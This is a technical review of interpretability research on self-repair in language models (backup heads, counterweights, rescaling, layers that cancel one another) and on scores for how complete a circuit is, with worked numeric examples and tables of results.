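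The contributions of errors in different layers also seem to overlap. Averaging the errors in a few neighbouring layers in the first part of the network had only a mild effect, but averaging the errors in all layers from 11 to 18 lowered performance to about 0.3.

The errors probably contain information about the subject. When the researchers replaced them with errors from a sentence whose subject differed in number (singular or plural), the model shifted towards the other verb form. This is evidence against the explanation that the errors contain nothing specific and that removing them only produces unusual activations from which later blocks cannot compute the right features. It is still unclear whether the information consists of features missing from the dictionary or of unfinished steps towards later features. The restoration experiment cannot settle this, because restoring a late result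 would help regardless of what had gone wrong before it.

### Self-repair from 2022 to 2024

The first well-known case of self-repair was the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they applied resample ablation to one attention or MLP block and measured how much each later block contributed to the logit of the model's preferred token.

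"The Hydra Effect" reports that after an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which is the effect named in the title. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues use the equation y = x + f to distinguish erasure from backup, where x is an upstream contribution and f is the response of a later part. If the later part erases x, then f = −x, and y is 0 with or without x. If the later part is a backup, f is 0 while x is intact and takes x's usual value when x is missing. Ablating x has no effect on y in either case, so one has to look at f in the intact model to tell them apart.

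*Copy Suppression* (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a token that earlier parts of the model already predict. If an ablation stops those parts from predicting the token, the head stops lowering its logit, which offsets some of the ablation's effect. This mechanism explained 39 percent of self-repair in one setting.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single attention heads in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without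 the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all the self-repair they observed.

#### Rescaling

One mechanism they identified involves no attention head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains becomes larger:

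Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

Here Δdirect is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the original logit is 10, Δdirect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2 percent change in scale offsets 38 percent of the change in the head's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, although they consider this figure rough. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly, so they recommend avoiding it or freezing the normalisation.

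Rescaling can also switch a feature on. A transcoder feature typically reads the stream after normalisation. If its input is 0.95 and its threshold is 1.0, a 10 percent fall in the normalisation denominator raises the input to 1.06 and switches the feature on, although no other part of the network has changed its output. An SAE feature that reads the residual stream before normalisation is affected only indirectly, through the blocks in between.

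#### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that erase part of what a head has written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In more than 40 percent of cases in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP block offset at least 10 percent of the tested head's direct effect.

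Different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of the tokens. An analyst who identifies the compensating neurons on one prompt therefore cannot assume they will matter on another.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads may be able to do the same job, each acting only if the job has not yet been done. If so, a backup head would not need to detect that anything had failed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups copied names too. The idea does not fit every head, because heads that perform basic operations, such as induction heads, do not seem to have backups of this kind.

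### Counterweights and the dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They say the parts that seem to compensate after an ablation already counteract the upstream signal in the intact model, and stop doing so when the ablation removes it. An ordinary ablation test compares only two states, so a part that switches on when the signal disappears can look identical to one that has responded in proportion to the signal all along.

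Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the stated fact. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer.

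The dose λ describes how much of the distinction between the two statements a core neuron still carries. If the neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to a value v gives

m = (a + a′)/2

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact. A dose of 0 sets the activation halfway between its values for the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the partner statement.

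To measure a later unit's contribution E_r, the researchers gave the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core adjusted to the matching dose, and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right answer disappeared. A negative contribution means that the unit was working against the right answer. They found that the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

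E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The constant own_r is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither statement, and γ_r is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ_r is a relay, which passes the signal on.

In an invented example, a core neuron activates at 8 on a true statement and at 2 on its false partner. A later unit has own_r = 0.2 and γ_r = −0.6.

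| Intervention on the core | Core activation | Dose | Later unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Mean ablation, with an average of 6 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Resample ablation, from a prompt with value 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner's value | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.67 | Outside the range where the line holds |

The unit follows the same rule throughout, but an analyst who used only resample ablation would see it go from opposing the right answer to supporting it, and might conclude that a backup had switched on. In this example, zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the core past the value for a false statement. The dose each standard ablation gives depends on the data and can differ from one prompt to the next.

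#### How well the line fits

The researchers tested 81 directions downstream of the core: neurons, attention-head output channels and directions from a decomposition of the weights. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B promotes the word "wrong". Summed over a true and a false statement, it reduced the preference for the right answers by 2.1 in the intact model and increased it by 1.1 at a dose of −1.

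Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict those at 0.5 and −0.5. The out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The new doses lay between those used for the fit, so other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well. This makes the result better evidence against a sudden switch than for an exactly straight line. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off.

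The weights also partly predicted which units would respond. Units tended to have larger slopes when the direction they read was closer to the core's output direction, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the view that the connection exists before any ablation. However, this closeness was about as strongly related to a unit's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to the slope.

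Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues tested for this effect. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 percent, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They say that their figure does not apply to deletions.

The study covers one task and one answer token, and the fitted line applies only to doses between −1 and 1. The team also selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere in a network. Counterweights are a well-supported explanation for this task, but the results do not rule out the other mechanisms of self-repair.

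### Are backup heads dormant?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe backups as parts that stay dormant until the main ones fail. The researchers re-examined the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main ones lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the change in the backups' output caused part of the repair.

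Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the name movers are removed. Their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that scores from the intact model alone can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and a part that does nothing.

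Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage at a similar depth, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to damage in general. In the second, the researchers froze normalisation. The backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, and the ranking improved to 98 percent, which indicates that rescaling had mostly added noise.

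Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the apparent backups were already responding to the name movers before the intervention.

The two accounts are closer than the terms "dormant" and "counterweight" suggest. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, and it can still support the right answer in the intact model. For example, with own_r = 1.1 and γ_r = −0.5, its contribution is 0.6 at a dose of 1 and 1.6 at a dose of −1, which resembles the rise that Gong and colleagues observed. The backups originally contributed 0.57, so they were not completely dormant as a group. Their response also grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual change better than a single switch. The comparison is only rough, because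 Gong and colleagues measured direct contributions and Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects.

An account of a pathway is incomplete if it omits a counterweight, because the counterweight is part of the computation even in the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup matters only for predicting what happens after an ablation.

### Layers that cancel the previous layer

Parts of a network also commonly oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not GPT-2 or Phi), the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and did not extend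 to layers further apart.

If two neighbouring contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Most of what a layer writes therefore survives the next layer, but the losses are uneven. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer of Llama 3.1 8B as a linear function and examined its response to the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. If the previous layer writes 1 unit along a direction and the next layer adds k units, 1 + k units remain. The values of k clustered around −1, which cancels the direction completely, and 0.5, which reinforces it.

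Patrawala and colleagues varied the size of the previous layer's contribution to check that the next layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition and reducing it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. This means the next layer was compensating for the loss, not just no longer opposing the contribution, although they caution that such a large edit puts the model in an unnatural state.

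These findings weaken the flow-graph assumption that a feature persists once a layer has written it. The next layer may cancel the feature immediately, and an SAE trained at a single layer cannot distinguish such short-lived features from lasting ones.

A short-lived feature can also make an ablation test misleading. If k is −1, the direction has a strength of 1 − 1 = 0 one layer later in the intact model, and it is also 0 if the analyst removes the feature. A downstream feature may therefore survive the removal because the removed feature had no lasting effect, rather than because there is a hidden backup. This explanation may fail if the next layer also used the removed feature to write something else.

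Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several candidate features, and that the next layer uses more context to remove the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next one removes those that do not fit. They did not test this hypothesis, and they measured the outputs of whole layers rather than individual SAE features. Their mechanism also does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

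### How much of this applies to SAE features

The best evidence for self-repair comes from studies of layers, attention heads and neurons, which mostly measure effects on the model's output. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question. None of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested came from an SAE. Compensation that restores an answer need not restore the feature an analyst is tracking, because the model can often reach the same answer through different features.

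For SAE features, incomplete removal is the better supported explanation. The experiment on subject-verb agreement showed that reconstruction errors can affect later features, and Li showed in vision models that the effect of removing a feature can depend on the dictionary. Untraced inputs are probably also common, since Kendiukhov found many upstream features for each downstream one in a model of cells.

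Learned features sometimes suppress other features, as in about a fifth of the links in Kendiukhov's first study and with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ablating a feature can therefore make another more active, but these experiments did not test whether that increase makes up for what the ablation removed. Any of the four causes could explain why some targets stayed active in Laptev and colleagues' experiment, so this result is not yet evidence of self-repair.

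### An order for the checks

The following steps separate the causes, starting with the easiest to rule out. They use an invented target with a threshold of 1.2 and an input of 3.0, of which the traced source directly supplies 2.0. Removing the source leaves an input of 1.6, so the target stays on.

1. Confirm the edit by measuring the source feature again. If another layer or token still contains it, remove it there too, in a separate run.
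2. Keep the source ablated and freeze the normalisation denominators at their original values. If the input falls to 1.4, rescaling supplied 0.2.
3. Also hold later attention and MLP blocks at their original outputs. If the input falls to 1.0, the target switches off, and changes in those outputs had supplied the missing 0.4. A frozen block still passes on whatever it originally computed from the source, so a target that stays on in this run may depend on the source indirectly.
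4. Divide the remaining 1.0 among its sources. Near-duplicates might supply 0.3, the reconstruction error 0.2, and unrelated features or other tokens 0.5. All of these were inputs in the intact model and belong in the account of the target.
5. If step 3 points to changed outputs, freeze the later parts in small groups to find those responsible. Compare each group with random groups of the same size.
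6. Weaken the source in steps and record the output of those parts. A gradual change suggests a counterweight, and a sudden one suggests a backup. For the target, record the input rather than the activation, because its threshold can make a gradual change look sudden.
7. Repeat the test with another kind of ablation and a second dictionary, and run the usual controls. Because the causes interact, changing the order of steps 2 and 3 may also change how much each seems to contribute.

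## Scoring completeness when parts of the network back each other up

Backups make completeness hard to score, because removing a part may change nothing if another part can do the same job. A two-part network shows how the proposed scores work in this case. Its output is max(a, b), the larger of two activations. Both are 1 on the prompt under study, ablation sets them to 0, and an analyst has found a circuit that contains only a.

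### One network, three scores

Let m(S) be the output when the parts in S run normally and the analyst ablates everything else. M is the full model, C is the circuit, ∅ is the empty set, and M∖C is the model without the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score a circuit with two ratios:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness ratio = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

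Faithfulness should be 1, and the completeness ratio should be 0 because nothing should remain once the circuit is removed. This ratio is unrelated to the graph completeness score of an attribution graph.

Wang and colleagues instead compare how the circuit and the model respond to the same damage. For any subset K of the circuit, they compute

Incompleteness score = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where F is average performance on the task, which is the same as m in this example. The score should be close to 0 for every K.

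| Score | Circuit {a} | Circuit {a, b} | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incompleteness score, K empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incompleteness score, K = {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness ratio | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits have the same faithfulness. Without a, the circuit {a} outputs 0, while b keeps the model's output at 1, so the incompleteness score is 1. The completeness ratio is also 1, because the model works as well without a as with it.

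The completeness ratio corresponds to the incompleteness score when K is the whole circuit. It needs only one ablation, but it can miss a backup. Suppose the output is u × max(a, b), where u is an upstream part with an activation of 1, and the circuit is {u, a}. Removing u and a brings the output to 0, so the completeness ratio is a perfect 0 even though the circuit omits b. The incompleteness score is 1 when K = {a}.

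Real circuits can contain such bottlenecks. Marks and colleagues traced the SAE features involved in subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Ablating a few nodes of their circuits removed the model's performance on the task, but reproducing that performance took far more nodes. For sentences with a relative clause after the subject, a circuit of 86 nodes reached a faithfulness of only 0.21. A completeness ratio near 0 may therefore mean only that the circuit contains a few parts on which everything else depends.

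### Searching for the removal that exposes a gap

To establish completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, an analyst would have to test every subset K of the circuit. That is already impractical for their 26 heads, and a circuit of 100 features has about 10³⁰ subsets. Testing only single heads and pairs among the 26 would take 351 removals, but would miss a backup that takes over only after three heads are removed.

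Wang and colleagues therefore sampled K in three ways. They drew random subsets, removed whole classes of heads with the same function, and built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the score. Random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact model's preference for the right name. Most of these subsets mixed heads with different functions, and the researchers could not explain them.

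Random subsets and whole classes exposed the gaps in the simpler circuit without backup heads, but under the greedy search that circuit did about as badly as the full one. The result depends on how one looks for K, so a low score on random subsets is weak evidence of completeness. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite this concern in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and instead measure how much the output changes when they remove the whole circuit. That avoids sampling but brings back the problem with bottlenecks.

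Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, criticise the incompleteness score. If K is empty, the score is just the difference in performance between the circuit and the model, so every unfaithful circuit also counts as incomplete. The score also measures only the effect of removing parts, not whether adding a part would improve the circuit.

Niels and Iván's oddest example is a network in which node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit {A, +1} gives the wrong output and counts as incomplete. Removing the +1 node makes it complete, although one would expect an incomplete circuit to be missing something. They also point out that a circuit must include every backup to score well, and that this requirement is debatable. Dormant backups matter only to an analyst who wants to predict the effects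 of an intervention.

Gong and colleagues avoid the search by choosing one set to remove in advance. For a primary set S, such as the three main name movers, they measure how much performance a circuit loses without it and compare this with the model's loss:

r(C) = F(C) − F(C∖S)

D = |r(M) − r(C)|

r is a difference, so a constant gap between the circuit's performance and the model's cancels out. This removes the overlap with faithfulness that Niels and Iván criticise.

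| Circuit | D |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the known backups | 0.30 |
| With eight heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' method | 0.24 |
| With heads chosen for a large effect after the name movers are gone | 0.18 |

The last selection scores best, but it probably doesn't contain the best heads. Ablating it together with the name movers had effects much less like those of ablating the known backups, and it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text more. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal through the wrong mechanism. The method also requires the analyst to know which primary set to remove.

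Another option is to remove the circuit and look for a second one. For max(a, b), removing a makes the output depend on b alone, so the search should find b. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this test to circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. It deleted the edges of a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran the same discovery method on what was left. In all four models, the rediscovered circuits had a faithfulness close to zero. This is good evidence against a compact backup, but the search could miss redundancy spread thinly over many edges, a limitation noted in the paper.

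### Removing parts and restoring parts

Chen and colleagues attribute incompleteness to how discovery methods test each part. Most use noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces a part's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the part's normal value. The two approaches give different results depending on how parts combine, which Chen and colleagues describe with three kinds of logic gate. In this table, a and b are 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one.

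| Gate | Output | Normal run | Normal run, a removed | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, a restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In an OR gate with inputs a and b, removing only a has no effect because b is still there. If both have been removed, restoring either one has the full effect, so denoising finds both. In an AND gate, removing either input breaks the gate but restoring only one is not enough, so removal finds both inputs and denoising misses them. Both methods find the inputs of an ADDER gate, because their contributions add up.

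A discovery method that removes parts one after another finds only one member of an OR gate, and the order of removal determines which. If the gate's members are a and b and the method tests a first, removing a doesn't change the output, so the method discards it. Removing b then changes the output, so the method keeps b. Testing b first would have kept a instead. Methods that estimate each part's effect from a gradient can miss both.

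The gates also explain why different circuits score well on faithfulness and removal tests. The smallest faithful circuit needs every member of each AND gate but only one member of each OR gate. These requirements are reversed for the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour. In the network u × max(a, b), u and the OR gate over a and b are the inputs to an AND gate, so removing u alone was enough to destroy the behaviour.

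Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit that does well under both noising and denoising. They also sort the edges by which approach finds them. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. The sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. If one circuit is much larger, some of its ADDER edges will be missing from the other and look like AND or OR edges.

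The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, three discovery methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model noticeably more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for the gradient-based method, as the theory predicts. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds, because the choice between interchangeable edges depended less on chance.

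In the circuit for completing names, OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates represent backups. Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates did, so finding every backup may add many edges without explaining much more of the normal behaviour. They describe the value of logically complete circuits as mainly theoretical so far.

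For features, the type of gate can depend on the threshold. In the earlier threshold example, two predecessors supply 1.2 and 0.9 of a target's input, and untraced sources supply 0.3. With a threshold of 1.0, either predecessor is enough to keep the target on, so they form an OR gate. With a threshold of 2.0, the target needs both, so they form an AND gate. If the analyst measures the input instead of whether the target is on, the predecessors form an ADDER gate at either threshold. An analyst who records the input can therefore find both predecessors by removing them one at a time, provided that nothing else responds to the removal.

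### Holding possible backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to account for backups without knowing in advance which parts they are. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

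The parts held fixed are called witnesses. In a network, they are parts downstream of the ones being tested, and the analyst keeps them at their values from the normal run, also called the clean run. If P is the set of parts to patch, W is the set of witnesses and Y is the model's preference for the right answer, the effect is

Effect(P; W) = Y(clean run) − Y(P patched, W held at clean values)

Patching here means replacing the parts' values with the ones they have on an alternative prompt. Freezing later blocks to find out why a target persisted after an ablation follows the same principle.

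Whether witnesses help depends on whether the backup is already active. In the original example, b is 1 whether a is on or off. In a second version, b is 0 while a is on and switches to 1 when a is off.

| Intervention | Output if b is always on | Output if b switches on only without a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate a | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate a, hold b at its clean value | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate a and b together | 0 | 0 |

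Holding part b fixed reveals the importance of part a only if b is inactive in the clean run. If b is already active, the analyst has to remove both parts together.

In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gives the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14, because other heads take over when the primary ones are gone. With witnesses, the primary heads score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which better reflects their roles in the intact model.

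Analysts rarely know which parts to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many choices of P and W. If a primary head and its backup are both in P, the score includes their joint effect. If the backup is in W, it is held fixed and cannot compensate for the primary head.

Sampling enough sets is too slow for large models, so the team developed JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets to test. Each attention head has a trainable score. At every step, the method adds random noise to the scores, patches the k heads with the highest noisy scores, and raises the scores of heads that help produce a large effect. It starts with large sets, which reveal joint effects, and moves to smaller ones, which help separate the contributions of individual heads. On GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. The method produces a ranking of the heads, from which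 the analyst can take a circuit of any size.

### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add three measures to faithfulness. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the analyst patches the circuit. In the notation used for the completeness ratio, it is

Kill = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Subtracting the completeness ratio from 1 gives the same expression:

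1 − (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Kill is therefore 1 minus the completeness ratio, as long as both use the same ablation and the same set of candidate parts. Published figures usually differ in both. For example, Marks and colleagues replace features with their averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues give attention heads the values they take on an alternative prompt. In the original example, the circuit {a} scores 0 on kill. For u × max(a, b), the circuit {u, a} scores a perfect 1 even though it omits b, so kill has the same weakness with bottlenecks.

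"Net" addresses part of this weakness, because a bottleneck often serves many tasks. It subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks:

Net = min(1, Kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, Kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2 on three others. The negative value counts as 0, so improving one task cannot make up for damaging another. The average damage to the other tasks is therefore 0.2, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A bottleneck that serves only the task under study would still score well.

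The circuit recognition score (CRS) summarises any of these measures over circuits of different sizes:

CRS = Σ w_j min(1, h_j) / Σ w_j

Here h_j is the result for the j-th circuit size, and the weight w_j depends on the spacing between sizes on a logarithmic scale. The step from 1 to 2 heads counts about as much as the step from 10 to 20, so rankings that put the important heads first score higher. In one comparison, the first ranking recovered the behaviour with very few heads, while the second recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1 percent of the heads, and then exceeded the intact model. The second ranking had the higher score on the usual measure, the area under the faithfulness curve (1.01 against 0.94), but the lower CRS (0.59 against 0.76).

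### How much accounting for interactions helps

The team compared JuntaLearner with other methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average CRS over the 15 task-model combinations and the lowest net score in any of them. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking by patching everything outside the circuit.

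| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

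With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates but is almost level with patching one head at a time, which ignores interactions. Its lead in the top row is larger partly because the researchers chose the settings with the highest CRS for each task and measure. Speed is a clearer advantage on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where training on the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, training was slower than patching.

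Witnesses contributed less than the name mover example suggests. The default settings for all three models use none. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, while in Qwen3 it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness. By contrast, training on large sets first helped in all three models. Witnesses may have helped less because the tests of kill let backups respond. A ranking learned with the backups held fixed may leave them out, but the circuit must include them for its removal to destroy the behaviour. Witnesses may therefore be more useful for working out what each part does in the intact model than for finding a complete set to remove.

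### Size and overshoot in a circuit for in-context learning

A complete circuit may have to be very large even when backups are not the main difficulty. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, from November 2026, studies how models label a sentence from a few labelled examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, no attention head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, the difference in log-probability between the right and the wrong label. A direct contribution of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads. Removing 20 of the heads that look up labels lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09. These heads behave more like an ADDER gate with many small inputs than like a few interchangeable backups.

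The study tested circuits by replacing the last-token outputs of all heads outside the circuit with their values on a similar prompt. It used two kinds of arbitrary label, symbols such as "foo" and rare words such as "zorp". The faithfulness ratio in the last column is the change in the margin divided by the size of the loss with no heads, plus 1.

| Heads kept, out of 1,152 | Change in margin (symbols / rare words) | Faithfulness (symbols / rare words) |
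|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 / −0.95 | 0 / 0 |
| 79 | −0.28 / −0.47 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| 189 | +0.89 / +1.26 | 2.29 / 2.33 |
| All | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60 percent of the margin. The other 110 heads came from tests that used ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. Many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary symbol, so a circuit that is complete for one kind of label may be incomplete for another.

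With 189 heads, the circuit's margin was more than twice the intact model's, because the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Removing only the heads in layers 20 to 27 that are outside the circuit raised the margin by 0.40 nats for symbols and 0.99 for rare words. The study still calls the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

Removal tests can fail to reveal that a circuit omits parts that oppose the answer. Suppose part *a* has an activation of 2, part *s* always equals half of *a*, and the output is *a* − *s*. The intact output is 1. A circuit containing only *a* outputs 2 when *s* is ablated, so its faithfulness is 2. But removing *a* also brings *s* to 0, so the output is 0 and the completeness ratio is a perfect 0. The same may be true of the 189 heads. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, removing them worsened performance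 by 0.61 nats on symbols and 1.00 on rare words, almost exactly as much as removing every head. The completeness ratio is therefore about 0, although the circuit omits heads that oppose the answer.

Which method looks best can depend on how a score treats overshoot, meaning faithfulness above 1. Wang and colleagues' |F(C) − F(M)| penalises overshoot, the area under the faithfulness curve rewards it, and CRS removes it by capping every value at 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of models and tasks from MIB, a public benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution had the larger area under the curve, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on a measure that penalises distance from the intact model in either direction, with a total of 9.1 against Matryoshka Attribution's 1.0. Analysts should therefore report the uncapped faithfulness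 value and treat anything well above 1 as a sign that parts are missing.

The test of the in-context learning circuit also covers only part of the computation. All heads ran normally at earlier tokens, so the test shows that the listed heads can read the stored labels, but not that they can store them. The result also depended on the replacement values. When the study used averages over ordinary text instead, the first version of the circuit, with 67 heads, did no better than randomly chosen heads.

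### Using the scores for feature pathways

These scores usually measure the model's answer, but a feature pathway is supposed to explain a target feature. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that methods which look only for effects on the output miss parts of the network that explain how an intermediate feature arises. Mueller gives the example of a circuit for a single feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. To score a pathway on its target feature, an analyst can let m be the target's input or activation.

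The test by Laptev and colleagues can then be read as a kill score. If the target would be off with every candidate source removed, the activation change after removing the traced predecessors equals kill. If the target stays on after the traced predecessors are removed, its completeness ratio is above 0. When the target's input is 2.4 and untraced sources supply 0.3 of that total, the ratio measured on the input is 0.3/2.4 = 0.125. When the input is 3.2 and untraced sources supply 1.1, the ratio is 1.1/3.2 ≈ 0.34. Both calculations assume that removing every candidate brings the input to 0 and that nothing else changes.

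The scores differ in how much evidence supports their use on features:

| Score or method | Where researchers have tried it | Use for a feature pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness ratio | SAE features and neurons | Ready to use |
| Incompleteness score | Attention heads | Same formula, but many more subsets |
| Noising and denoising combined | Edges in GPT-2 small | Should work with pairs of prompts, but untested |
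| Kill | Attention heads | Follows from the completeness ratio |
| Net | Attention heads | Needs other targets or tasks for comparison |
| Witnesses and JuntaLearner | Mainly attention heads | Possible in principle, but untested |

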